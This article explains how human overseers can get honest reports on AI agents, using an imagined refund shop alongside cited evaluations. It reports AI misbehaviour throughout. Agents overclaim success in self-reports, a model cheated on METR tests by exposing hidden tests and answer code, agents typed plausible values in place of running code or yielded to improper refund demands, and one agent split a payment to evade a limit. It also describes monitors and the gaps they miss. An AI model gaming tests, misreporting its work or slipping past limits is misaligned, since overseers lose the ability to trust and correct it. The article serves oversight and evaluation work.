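# Reporting to human overseers on AI agents: what to report, to whom, and how to keep reports honest

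## What is a report on an AI agent, and why do overseers depend on it?

A report on an AI agent is an account of the agent's work that reaches someone responsible for it. It can be the paragraph the agent writes when it finishes, a chart of last week's completed jobs, or an auditor's findings three months later. Firms now give agents jobs with many steps that nobody watches from start to finish, and for most of these jobs the report is all a responsible person ever sees.

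An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An engineer can read a program before it runs and work out how it will respond to a given input. An agent decides what to do after it receives the goal. Its tools and permissions limit its actions, but there is no script that shows beforehand which actions it will take within those limits, so anyone who wants to know what it did has to find out afterwards.

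### One refund, from instruction to final message

An imaginary online shop uses AI agents to handle 50,000 customer refunds a month. The shop is the operator, the organisation that runs the agents and is responsible for them. One employee is the overseer, who has the duty and the power to correct, stop or approve what the agents do.

A customer writes that her coffee grinder arrived in pieces and that she wants her $64 back. The software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, hands the agent her message and a set of tools. The agent then works through the case:

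1. It looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows refunds of up to $100 without a manager's approval.
2. It calls the identity check, which returns a match.
3. It calls the payment system with the amount, $64, and gets back a reference number.
4. It calls the email tool to send a confirmation, and the tool returns a time-out error.
5. It sets the ticket to "resolved" and writes its final message: identity verified, $64 refunded, confirmation sent.

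A run is a single attempt by an agent at a task. As the agent calls its tools, the harness records each call and its result in a log. The agent's final message is its self-report.

Anthropic's January 2026 engineering post *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a log a "transcript", "trace" or "trajectory". It distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. In the refund run, the customer got her $64 but no email, so the self-report is right about the money and wrong about the confirmation. This kind of false statement is called an overclaim, and here the agent's own log contradicts it.

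Even one missing email can matter, because a customer who hears nothing may write again, and the agent may pay her a second $64 on its next run.

### Eleven seconds a run

The log contains the error, but the overseer doesn't have time to read every log. If she works 160 hours a month, she has 11.5 seconds for each of the 50,000 runs, which is about enough to read the self-report. Reading every log, at three minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, the full working time of nearly sixteen people. With that many people, the shop could issue the refunds without the agent.

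Foster treats human attention as the scarce resource in overseeing agents. One person may be able to supervise one agent in detail, but with hundreds, she needs summaries and escalation rules to decide which ones to examine. Agents also act between her observations, so by the time she notices a problem, the choices that caused it may be far back in the record.

Even when people oversee only one agent, they tend to approve fewer of its individual steps as they gain experience. CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, cites figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 about its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to be monitoring it differently rather than less.

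Research on older machinery gives some reason to worry that overseers who have other work to do will miss failures. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See covering autopilots, ship navigation and plant controllers, describes experiments in which people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. When people had several tasks and the automation was highly reliable, they came to trust it too much and caught fewer failures. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

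### Five reports on the same run

Nobody can read everything, so operators rely on several kinds of report, which are most usefully sorted by who or what writes them.

| Report | Who or what writes it | What it contains about the $64 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | Identity verified, $64 refunded, confirmation sent |
| Log | The harness, as the agent calls each tool | Every call with its time and result, including the email tool's time-out error |
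| Dashboard | Software that computes summary statistics, to a design that people chose | One more "resolved" ticket among 50,000, and $64 more in the monthly total |
| Alert | A monitor: software, often another AI model, that reads logs and flags runs | Either nothing at all, or a warning that the final message claims an email and the email call failed |
| Audit finding | A person who examines a sample of runs afterwards | In 4 of 200 sampled runs, the customer never received the confirmation that the agent reported |

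A summary statistic is a number computed over many runs, such as a completion rate. In this shop, the dashboard counts tickets with the status "resolved", and the agent sets that status. The chart's figure for resolved tickets is therefore compiled from 50,000 of the agent's own claims, even though it looks like a measurement.

The monitor raises an alert only for what its builders set it to detect. A rule that fires on refunds above $100 raises no alert about the coffee grinder. A more ambitious monitor works during the run. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), a set of experiments in a simulated back office, a second model acts as supervisor. Before each action that the agent cannot undo, the supervisor receives the task, the list of tools, the steps so far and the pending action. It can let the action proceed or, once per run, replace it with another. Needless interventions and missed mistakes both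 count against it. In the shop, such a check would naturally come just before the payment in step 3, but it would not cover the email in step 4.

The auditor's advantage is access to a record that neither the agent nor its harness writes. The log of the agent's actions can show that the agent called the email tool and what the tool returned. To find out whether a message reached the customer, the auditor checks the mail gateway's delivery log.

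These reports also serve different kinds of oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides into three layers. Real-time oversight means halting or overriding a single output before it does harm, and it uses alerts. Systemic oversight means watching behaviour over many tasks to retrain or redesign the system, which calls for summary statistics. Compliance oversight means enforcing regulations and contracts, and it draws on audit findings.

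### Where the information goes missing

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce risk. A report matters to the extent that it makes monitoring or intervention possible. For that to happen, they say, the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly, she must have the authority and skill to act, and a workable intervention must exist. A single fact, such as the failed email, can be lost at any of four stages along this path.

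The first is recording. Many email tools return "ok" as soon as they place a message in a queue. If the shop's tool worked that way and the message never left the queue, the log would contain no error, and even a careful reader couldn't detect the failure from it.

The second is selecting what to include, because every report shorter than the log leaves most of the log out. In the grinder run, the self-report omits the error recorded in the log. The dashboard omits it too, because nobody designed it to count failed emails.

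Delivery, the third stage, is easy to neglect, perhaps because it is dull. A monitor can send a correct alert to a shared inbox on a Friday night, where it might go unread until Monday.

The last step is acting on the report, which includes understanding it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but consequential errors in a display that listed an agent's steps. An overseer may also understand the problem but lack permission to pause the agents. Gaube and colleagues consider this the most serious failure, because an organisation that makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so has only the appearance of human control.

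Losses compound across the four stages. Suppose that 1,000 of the month's 50,000 runs go wrong in ways that need correcting, and that each stage passes on 90 percent of the problems that reach it. Then 900 problems enter the record, 810 make it into a report, 729 reach the overseer and 656 are corrected, so about a third never are. A better dashboard would not help with the 100 that never entered the record. The percentages are invented, but losses would compound in much the same way at other rates.

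### The author of the account

The underlying problem is that the party that knows most about the work also writes the account of it. People have long used receipts and inspections to deal with this problem in builders, contractors and subordinates. Automation researchers rarely had to deal with it, because for decades machines did not write accounts of themselves.

In the standard statement of the older view, Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a machine or someone else will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, so it needs to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. If the overseer believes that the agents handle 99 refunds in 100 correctly, and they do, her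 trust is calibrated. If the true figure is 90, she overtrusts them, and Lee and See call the resulting failure misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours. The opposite error is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

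An overseer's trust should match the agents' reliability on each kind of task, not only on average. Suppose the agents get 99 in 100 domestic refunds right but only 85 in 100 foreign-currency refunds. If an overseer trusts them almost equally on both, her trust has what Lee and See call poor resolution, and she will spend too much of her limited time checking domestic refunds.

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that can support trust in automation: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works), and purpose (what its designers built it for). People can seldom observe these directly and usually learn about them through a display, so the quality of their trust depends on what the display contains and how it presents it. Much of Lee and See's advice is therefore for designers, who should show past performance and intermediate results, and aim for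 appropriate trust rather than greater trust.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) points out that research on trust in automation assumed a person had designed the information the operator saw. An engineer, for example, decides what a pressure gauge measures and can test the gauge against the boiler. That assumption no longer holds for language-model agents, because the model that does the work also writes the summary afterward. If the model mistook the time-out in step 4 for a success, its final message in step 5 can repeat the mistake. The shop can prescribe headings for that message, but the agent still writes the text under them.

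The form of these summaries can also mislead overseers. Lee and See found that trust tends to rise when a display presents concrete details in a consistent, clearly organised way, and that it often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what the system can do. A language model's summary can be just as concrete and well organised when it reports sending an email that never went out.

An agent's self-report can be wrong even when the agent has no intention to deceive. The agents tested in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) were not pressured or told to lie, and their context already contained the tool records that would expose a false claim. Self-reports are still wrong often enough that users complain. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had not updated one of fifteen files, though it reported that it had.

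An overseer who reads only self-reports cannot discover any of this. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that assessing calibration directly means comparing a person's trust with independent evidence of how the system performs. In one respect, agents are easier to check than builders, because the harness routinely keeps a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich base their whole method on this log. The agent writes its initial plan and its final report but not the log of its tool calls, so a reader can check both against the log.

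Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, ask for more than that. They call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's narrative can confirm that the work succeeded, kept to policy and caused no important side effects. They also distinguish the party that delegates a task from the people it affects, and they count those people's complaints among the inputs to verification. In the grinder run, the customer is the best-placed witness because she knows that no email came. But none of the five reports goes to her, and none comes from her unless the shop arranges it.

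## What should a report on an agent's performance contain?

At the end of each month, the overseer at the refund shop decides whether to let the agents pay out larger sums, take a permission away from them, put more staff on approvals, or stop the agents. A figure belongs in her report if it could change one of those decisions. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as observation against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, so she should also write down in advance what value of each figure would make her act.

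Eight kinds of information meet that standard: outcomes, reliability over repeated runs, irreversible actions, permissions used, human interventions, incidents and near misses, cost, and the share of runs the monitor did not cover.

### Claimed and verified completion

Outcomes help overseers decide whether the agents should be doing the job at all. Suppose the agents report 48,000 of the month's 50,000 runs, or 96 percent, as complete. An employee draws 400 of the reported completions at random and checks each one against the payment ledger, which neither the agents nor their harness writes. In 352 cases, or 88 percent, the right amount went to the right customer. In 17 no money moved, and in 31 the agent paid the wrong amount or refunded the wrong order.

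The 96 percent is a count of claims, and the 88 percent is an estimate of how many of those claims are true. Together they imply about 42,240 correct refunds, or 84 percent of all runs, and about 5,760 closed tickets where the refund is missing or wrong. An overseer planning to raise the agents' $100 limit because of the 96 percent would have good reason to wait.

The shop checks only a sample of claims because a person has to compare each payment with the order and the refund policy. If software can make that comparison, it should check all 48,000 claims, and there will be no sampling error to report.

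Experiments also show that a run can end cleanly with the wrong result. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, including refunds, and graded each run mainly on the final state of the databases. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid actions, and some agents changed the wrong record and still reported success. In most failures, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked.

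### Definition, denominator, period, interval

A completion rate means little unless the reader knows what counts as complete. The grinder run counts as a success if the shop requires only a correct payment, but not if it also requires the confirmation email. Either definition is fine as long as the shop uses the same one every month.

The denominator of the completion rate is easier to manipulate. Suppose the agents passed 1,500 of the remaining 2,000 runs to staff and gave up on 500. If the shop leaves out the handovers, the reported rate rises from 96 percent (48,000 of 50,000) to 99 percent (48,000 of 48,500), although no more customers have received their money.

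The period matters because agents change. Suppose the shop moves to a new version of its agent mid-month, and half of the 400 sampled runs come from each version. If 188 were correct before the change and 164 after it, the monthly figure is still 352, or 88 percent, but performance has fallen from 94 percent to 82 percent. An average can also stay level while some tasks get worse and others improve. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies paired statistical tests to repeated runs of the same tasks to detect changes in each one.

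The figure also depends on chance, since another sample of 400 runs would have given a slightly different one. The usual 95 percent interval is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 400), or about 3 points either way. If next month's sample comes out at 90 percent, the overseer can't yet say that the agents have improved.

Intervals for test suites take more care, because the agent may attempt each test task several times. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate run-to-run noise from differences between tasks. With M tasks and N attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

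(τ² + the average of ρ(1 − ρ)/N) / M,

where ρ is the agent's chance of success on a given task and τ² is the variance of that chance across tasks. Extra attempts shrink only the part of the formula that contains N. Suppose the average success rate is 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points between tasks. Then 100 tasks tried 20 times each give a standard error of 2.1 points, and so do 200 tasks tried once each, with a tenth of the runs. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the shop tests only domestic refunds, it learns nothing about foreign-currency ones, however often it repeats the test.

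### Reliability over repeated runs

To decide which refunds an agent can process unattended, the overseer needs to know how consistently the agent gets them right. The usual measure is the probability that all of k runs succeed. If each run succeeds 90 percent of the time and the runs are independent, the probability that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. A customer who returns eight items, each handled in a separate run, would have a 57 percent chance of at least one mistake.

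*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced this measure as pass^k ("pass hat k"). In the benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. A run passes if the final database matches the correct one and the agent has told the customer what she needed to know. The estimate of pass^k for one task is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten trials, 36 of the 45 possible pairs contain no failure, so the estimate for k = 2 is 80 percent. These estimates are then averaged over tasks. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, passed about 61 percent of single runs and passed all eight runs on about 25 percent of the tasks.

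Those GPT-4o figures are out of date, and the benchmark has known faults. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. According to *J-tau* (2026), some tasks are still invalid after revisions, and the scoring overestimates some models.

Multiplication would have predicted a success rate of 2 percent for GPT-4o (0.61⁸), far below 25 percent. Multiplying assumes that every task is equally hard, but in practice failures cluster on particular tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of single runs and solved 47.5 percent of tasks on all 20 runs. The figures for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, were 57.4 and 17.6 percent, so the gap between the two models grew from 9 points to 30. The choice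 of measure can also make an agent look better than it is. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11 percent every time.

Failures are easier to manage when they cluster in one kind of task. If the agents always get domestic refunds right and always get foreign-currency refunds wrong, the overseer can send the foreign-currency ones to staff. She can't do this if they fail at random on one refund in ten. The report should therefore break reliability down by kind of task. It should also break it down by task length, because *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that agents accumulate errors over more steps as tasks get longer. The shop has to measure reliability on test cases and reset the test database between attempts. Otherwise the agent's second attempt starts with an order that it has already refunded.

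Reports may still need this line as models improve. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability gains were moderate on *τ-bench* and close to nil on a benchmark of open-ended research tasks. This evidence is limited because the study used only two benchmarks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

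### Actions, runs and fleets

A report can describe performance per action, per run, or across the fleet (all of an operator's agents), and the choice affects which problems are visible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes its staff's use of a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI's safety controls checked one action at a time, and the company found that each step could look acceptable while the sequence produced an outcome nobody would have approved.

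The refund shop could have the same problem. A customer wants $240 back, and the agent sends her three payments of $80. Each payment is under the $100 limit, so a check on single payments passes all three. Only someone who looks at the whole run can see that the agent paid out $240 without a manager's approval.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire run and can halt it and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The episode is good evidence that operators need to look at whole runs, but it is weaker evidence that this monitor works, because OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and gave no catch rate.

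Other problems are visible only when the whole fleet's work is viewed together. Three hundred refunds for the same model of coffee grinder may each be correct, but together they suggest a defective batch or organised fraud.

### Actions, permissions and people

**Actions that nobody can undo** need their own line in the report because they show where a person should approve in advance. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review irreversible or high-impact ones. The shop should report how many payments it cannot recall, their total value and the largest one. An average would hide the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a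 catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still score well.

The report should list the **permissions used** alongside the permissions granted, so the shop can see which ones it can withdraw. If the agents can change delivery addresses but never did so in 50,000 runs, that permission adds risk and no benefit.

**Human interventions** matter for staffing decisions, but the raw count is ambiguous. If managers refuse 6 of 1,200 requests for large refunds, either the agents are making sensible requests or the managers have stopped reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request and how many planted errors they catch. If the shop plants 20 errors and the managers catch 9, the low refusal rate is little evidence that the agents' requests are sensible.

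The overseer can use **incidents and near misses** to decide what to fix first, and the worst of them can't wait for a monthly report. In one run that OpenAI describes, its model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. A report that counts only damage would omit this. A rise in near misses may simply mean that the shop has become better at finding them. The shop also can't rely on its sample of 400 runs to find incidents and near misses, because a sample of that size will usually miss anything that happens once in 10,000 runs.

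**Cost** helps overseers decide whether to keep using the agents, and the useful figure is cost per correct refund. If model fees and staff time come to $29,000, each claimed refund costs 60 cents and each correct one costs 69 cents. Milletarì and Kundu recommend reporting retries, tool calls and token use (the amount of text the model processes) alongside success rates, because an agent can get the right result in an expensive way.

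**The share of runs the monitor did not cover** affects how far the overseer can trust the incident count. If the monitor was down for three days and missed 5,000 runs, the report could show no incidents for those days even if some occurred.

### When several agents share a job

Suppose the shop splits its refund work, so that one agent reads the complaint, another applies the policy and a third sends the money. Each has its own context and log, so, as Reid and colleagues write, "no single log captures the full reasoning chain in one place". They distinguish incomplete records from complete records in which the decisive step is hard to find. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better record-keeping doesn't help with this last problem, though it helps with the other two.

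In one reported case from mid-2025, four agents were organising an event together when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Someone who read only one agent's log could not have worked out why the search went on so long.

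Reid and colleagues recommend a record of every handoff between agents, an identity for each agent, and a readable format for handoffs that names the sender, the receiver and the delegated task. They also recommend assigning responsibility to people in advance, so that it doesn't depend on identifying which agent was at fault. For the shop, this means giving each refund one set of figures and one case number that all three agents use.

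### Where the figures come from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes three measures that would supply much of this information. An agent identifier marks an agent's output, for example with a header on its request to the payment system, to show that an agent sent it and perhaps which one. It can come with an "agent card" that lists the agent's goals, tools and permissions, earlier incidents, and the people responsible. Real-time monitoring flags problems as they happen and doesn't require stored logs, but it can catch only what software can recognise immediately. Activity logs preserve inputs and outputs for later investigation, with more detail for riskier work.

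Detailed logs reduce privacy, since a record of what an agent did for a customer also contains information about that customer. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each reader only the detail that the purpose requires. The overseer might receive totals, while an auditor investigating a complaint sees the named run. They offered these measures as options for further study and did not test them.

Logging standards now cover some of this information. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, still marked as in development in an April 2026 copy, define names for operations such as invoking an agent and executing a tool. The fields include the agent's identity and version, the conversation, the model, the tokens used and, if the operation failed, the type of error, such as "timeout".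 According to Greptime (2026), a software vendor that traced the release history, later versions added fields for tool calls, evaluation results and workflows.

A team that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions can work out token costs, count errors and compare versions. Recording instructions and messages is optional, so the team has to turn it on. The fields that OpenTelemetry requires or recommends for invoking an agent don't cover whether a person approved an action or whether anyone could reverse it, so the team has to add those itself.

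### A specimen report

**Refund agents, 1–30 June. 50,000 runs. Responsible: head of customer service. Intervals are 95 percent.**

| Item | Result | How the shop counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 48,000 of 50,000 (96%) | Tickets that the agents marked "resolved"; they passed 1,500 runs to staff and gave up on 500 | None on this figure alone |
| Verified completion | 352 of 400 (88%; 85–91%) | Random sample of claimed completions, compared with the payment ledger; right amount, right order | Keep the $100 limit |
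| Verified completion by version | Old: 188 of 200 (94%; 91–97%). New: 164 of 200 (82%; 77–87%) | Same sample; the version changed on 16 June | Return to the old version |
| Reliability | 142 of 200 test cases correct eight times out of eight (71%; 65–77%) | Database reset before each attempt; most failures in foreign currency | Send foreign-currency refunds to staff |
| Actions that nobody can undo | 46,000 payments, $2.9 million; largest $480 | Payment ledger, all runs | Hold each payment for an hour so that staff can cancel it |
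| Permissions | Change of delivery address: no uses | Tool calls in the logs, all runs | Withdraw the permission |
| Human interventions | Managers refused 6 of 1,200 requests and caught 9 of 20 planted errors | Refunds above $100 | Give each manager fewer requests |
| Incidents and near misses | 5 incidents, 14 near misses | Double payments and breaches of the $100 limit, completed or attempted, in the 45,000 runs monitored | Block second payments on an order |
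| Cost | $0.69 per correct refund | $29,000 in model fees and staff time, divided by an estimated 42,240 correct refunds | Continue |
| Runs not monitored | 5,000 (10%) | Monitor down, 21–23 June | Read a sample of those logs |

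## When is a summary statistic enough, and when are the logs needed?

Nearly every line of that specimen report is a summary statistic, and the overseer needs nothing more for most of the decisions in its last column. To decide whether to keep the $100 limit, for example, she needs to know how often the agents pay the right amount, not what happened in any one run.

A summary statistic is enough here because wrong payments are common, staff can recognise them by a fixed rule, and she only wants to know how many there are. She needs the logs when she wants to know why payments went wrong, or when a problem is so new that nobody has written a rule to count it.

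A summary statistic can seem sufficient but leave out something the overseer needs to know, such as the mix of tasks, a rare case, or the rule for what counted as a success.

### A changing mix of tasks

One of the shop's product lines brings in 1,000 refunds a month, and staff check every one.

| | Easy refunds correct | Hard refunds correct | All refunds correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 485 of 500 (97%) | 325 of 500 (65%) | 810 of 1,000 (81%) |
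| Month two | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |

The agents got worse at both kinds of refund, yet the overall rate rose by more than 10 points because easy refunds, which have the higher rate, went from half of the total to nine tenths. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. To remove the effect of the mix, the shop can apply month two's rates to month one's mix, which gives 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5 percent. With the mix held constant, performance fell by 3.5 points.

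The shop can easily cause this itself. Once it sends foreign-currency refunds to staff, the agents' average will probably rise even if they handle refunds no better than before. An overseer who mistakes the rise for improvement might then raise the $100 limit. An overseer could also make the opposite mistake, because a better agent's average may fall if the shop gives it harder refunds.

If the shop records the type of each refund, it can correct for the mix of types without anyone reading a log. But a breakdown can use only the categories the shop records. If failures cluster in orders paid for with gift cards, and the shop doesn't record the payment method, no table will show the pattern, though someone who reads the logs of twenty failures will probably notice it.

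### Rare events

Suppose the overseer spends 15 hours reading 300 logs chosen at random from the month's 50,000 runs. She is looking for wrongful refunds, meaning payments to customers who were owed nothing, and finds none. How many could there still be among all 50,000 runs?

Let p be the share of runs that contain a wrongful refund. A randomly chosen log is clean with probability 1 − p, so n logs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. She can rule out any value of p that would make a clean sample very unlikely, which by convention means a probability below 5 percent. The highest rate she can't rule out is the solution of

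(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, p is 0.99 percent, or about 500 wrongful refunds a month. When p is small, it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p. To halve the highest rate she can't rule out, she therefore has to read twice as many logs.

The same reasoning gives the chance of finding a problem that does exist. The probability that n logs contain at least one wrongful refund is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, or 50 a month, then 300 logs contain at least one only 26 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance, she needs

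n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) = 2,995 logs.

Reading 3,000 logs at three minutes each takes 150 hours, almost her whole working month, and she can expect to see about three cases. Both formulas also assume that she recognises every wrongful refund she reads. If she misses half of them, she needs about 6,000 logs.

If a rare event doesn't appear in a random sample of runs, the shop can therefore put an upper limit on how common it is. To find cases of it, the shop needs either a rule that software can apply to every run or a way to choose which logs to read.

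### A hidden scoring rule

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, gives a clear example of how much a scoring rule can matter. It summarises a model's ability in one number, the 50 percent time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the human completion time of software tasks that a model solves with 50 percent probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of many lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

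In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some attempts, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR could score these attempts in three ways:

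| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The discarded attempts were like the rest |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Exploiting the test is as good as doing the task |

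The same choice arises in simpler tests. Suppose the shop gives an agent 100 test refunds. The agent handles 60 correctly, gets 20 wrong, and copies the other 20 answers from the answer key, which it finds in the test folder. Its success rate is 60 percent if the copied answers count as failures, 80 percent if they count as successes, and 75 percent (60 of 80) if the shop leaves them out.

METR's results vary much more widely because the point where the curve crosses 50 percent depends heavily on the longest tasks. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, several informative long tasks had no data left. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

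METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Publishing all three figures let readers see how much the result depended on the rule for scoring cheating. If METR had published only the 11.3 hours, even with the interval, readers could not have worked out the other two figures, because doing so requires a label on each attempt showing whether the model cheated.

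The choice of cheating rule changed GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by a factor of more than 20. Other choices in the analysis matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a forum post by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Fithian also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading time horizons alongside plots that show how well the statistical model behind them fits.

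Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, now reports cheating as a separate measure. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, the probability of cheating on the center's benchmark ranges from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok. The refund shop could likewise separately report runs in which an agent pays the right amount but skips the identity check, so that readers can decide whether to count them as successes.

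Some work cannot be scored automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, even though the completion rate could have been 100 percent.

### Faults that researchers found in the logs

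In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs, and published every log. For some benchmarks, they used a language model to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

Some of the faults had inflated the scores. On a web research benchmark, agents came across the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases, though in at least two runs the agent saw the answer and kept working without using it. On a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results, some agents guessed the results or typed plausible values into the code instead of running it.

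Other faults had lowered the scores. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the test environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar discovery on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly, and its attempts looked slow and confused. OpenAI's staff found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the harness, but others can at least test its explanation by changing the settings. Nobody could have told from the score alone whether the model was weak or was losing its reasoning between actions.

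The customer-service logs are the closest to the refund shop. One agent refunded $200 for a flight delay when the rules allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. Benchmarks of this kind typically score such a run zero, the same as a run in which the agent does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues later found, again through the logs, that the harness for these runs had given the agents examples from the test itself, so they excluded the harness from their results. These cases show that agents can mishandle other people's money, but not how often they do.

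Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) generalize from findings like these in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Someone who deploys an agent because of its score assumes that the score reflects its ability, that the ability carries over to real work, and that the agent does the work safely. The researchers argue that an evaluator can check those assumptions only by looking at how the agent reached its results.

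Their main evidence comes from the airline tasks of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be faulty: in nine the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 percent across the same 13 models. The two averages imply that the agents passed under 2 percent of the faulty tasks in all five attempts.

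That correction has limits because Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost always failed, which made them much more likely to find faults that lowered the score than faults that raised it. People who read the same material also disagree about which tasks are faulty. An Amazon team had separately listed 24, and only 20 of those are on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

Kirgis and colleagues also looked at 13 valid tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade, although their pass^5 scores were about equal. The sample is small and both models are old, but a shop that chose between them on the score alone would miss the difference that matters most to it. Paying customers who insist soon attracts more of them, which does more harm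 than the complaint caused by a wrongly refused refund.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent reaches a correct result matters, because a benchmark is meant to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not survive a change of harness. The objection that only outcomes matter has more force for the shop, whose runs are real refunds rather than predictions. But an agent that skips the identity check and happens to pay the right person still leaves the shop open to the next impostor. The ledger entry would be the same either way, so only the log shows that the agent skipped the check.

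### The costs of logs

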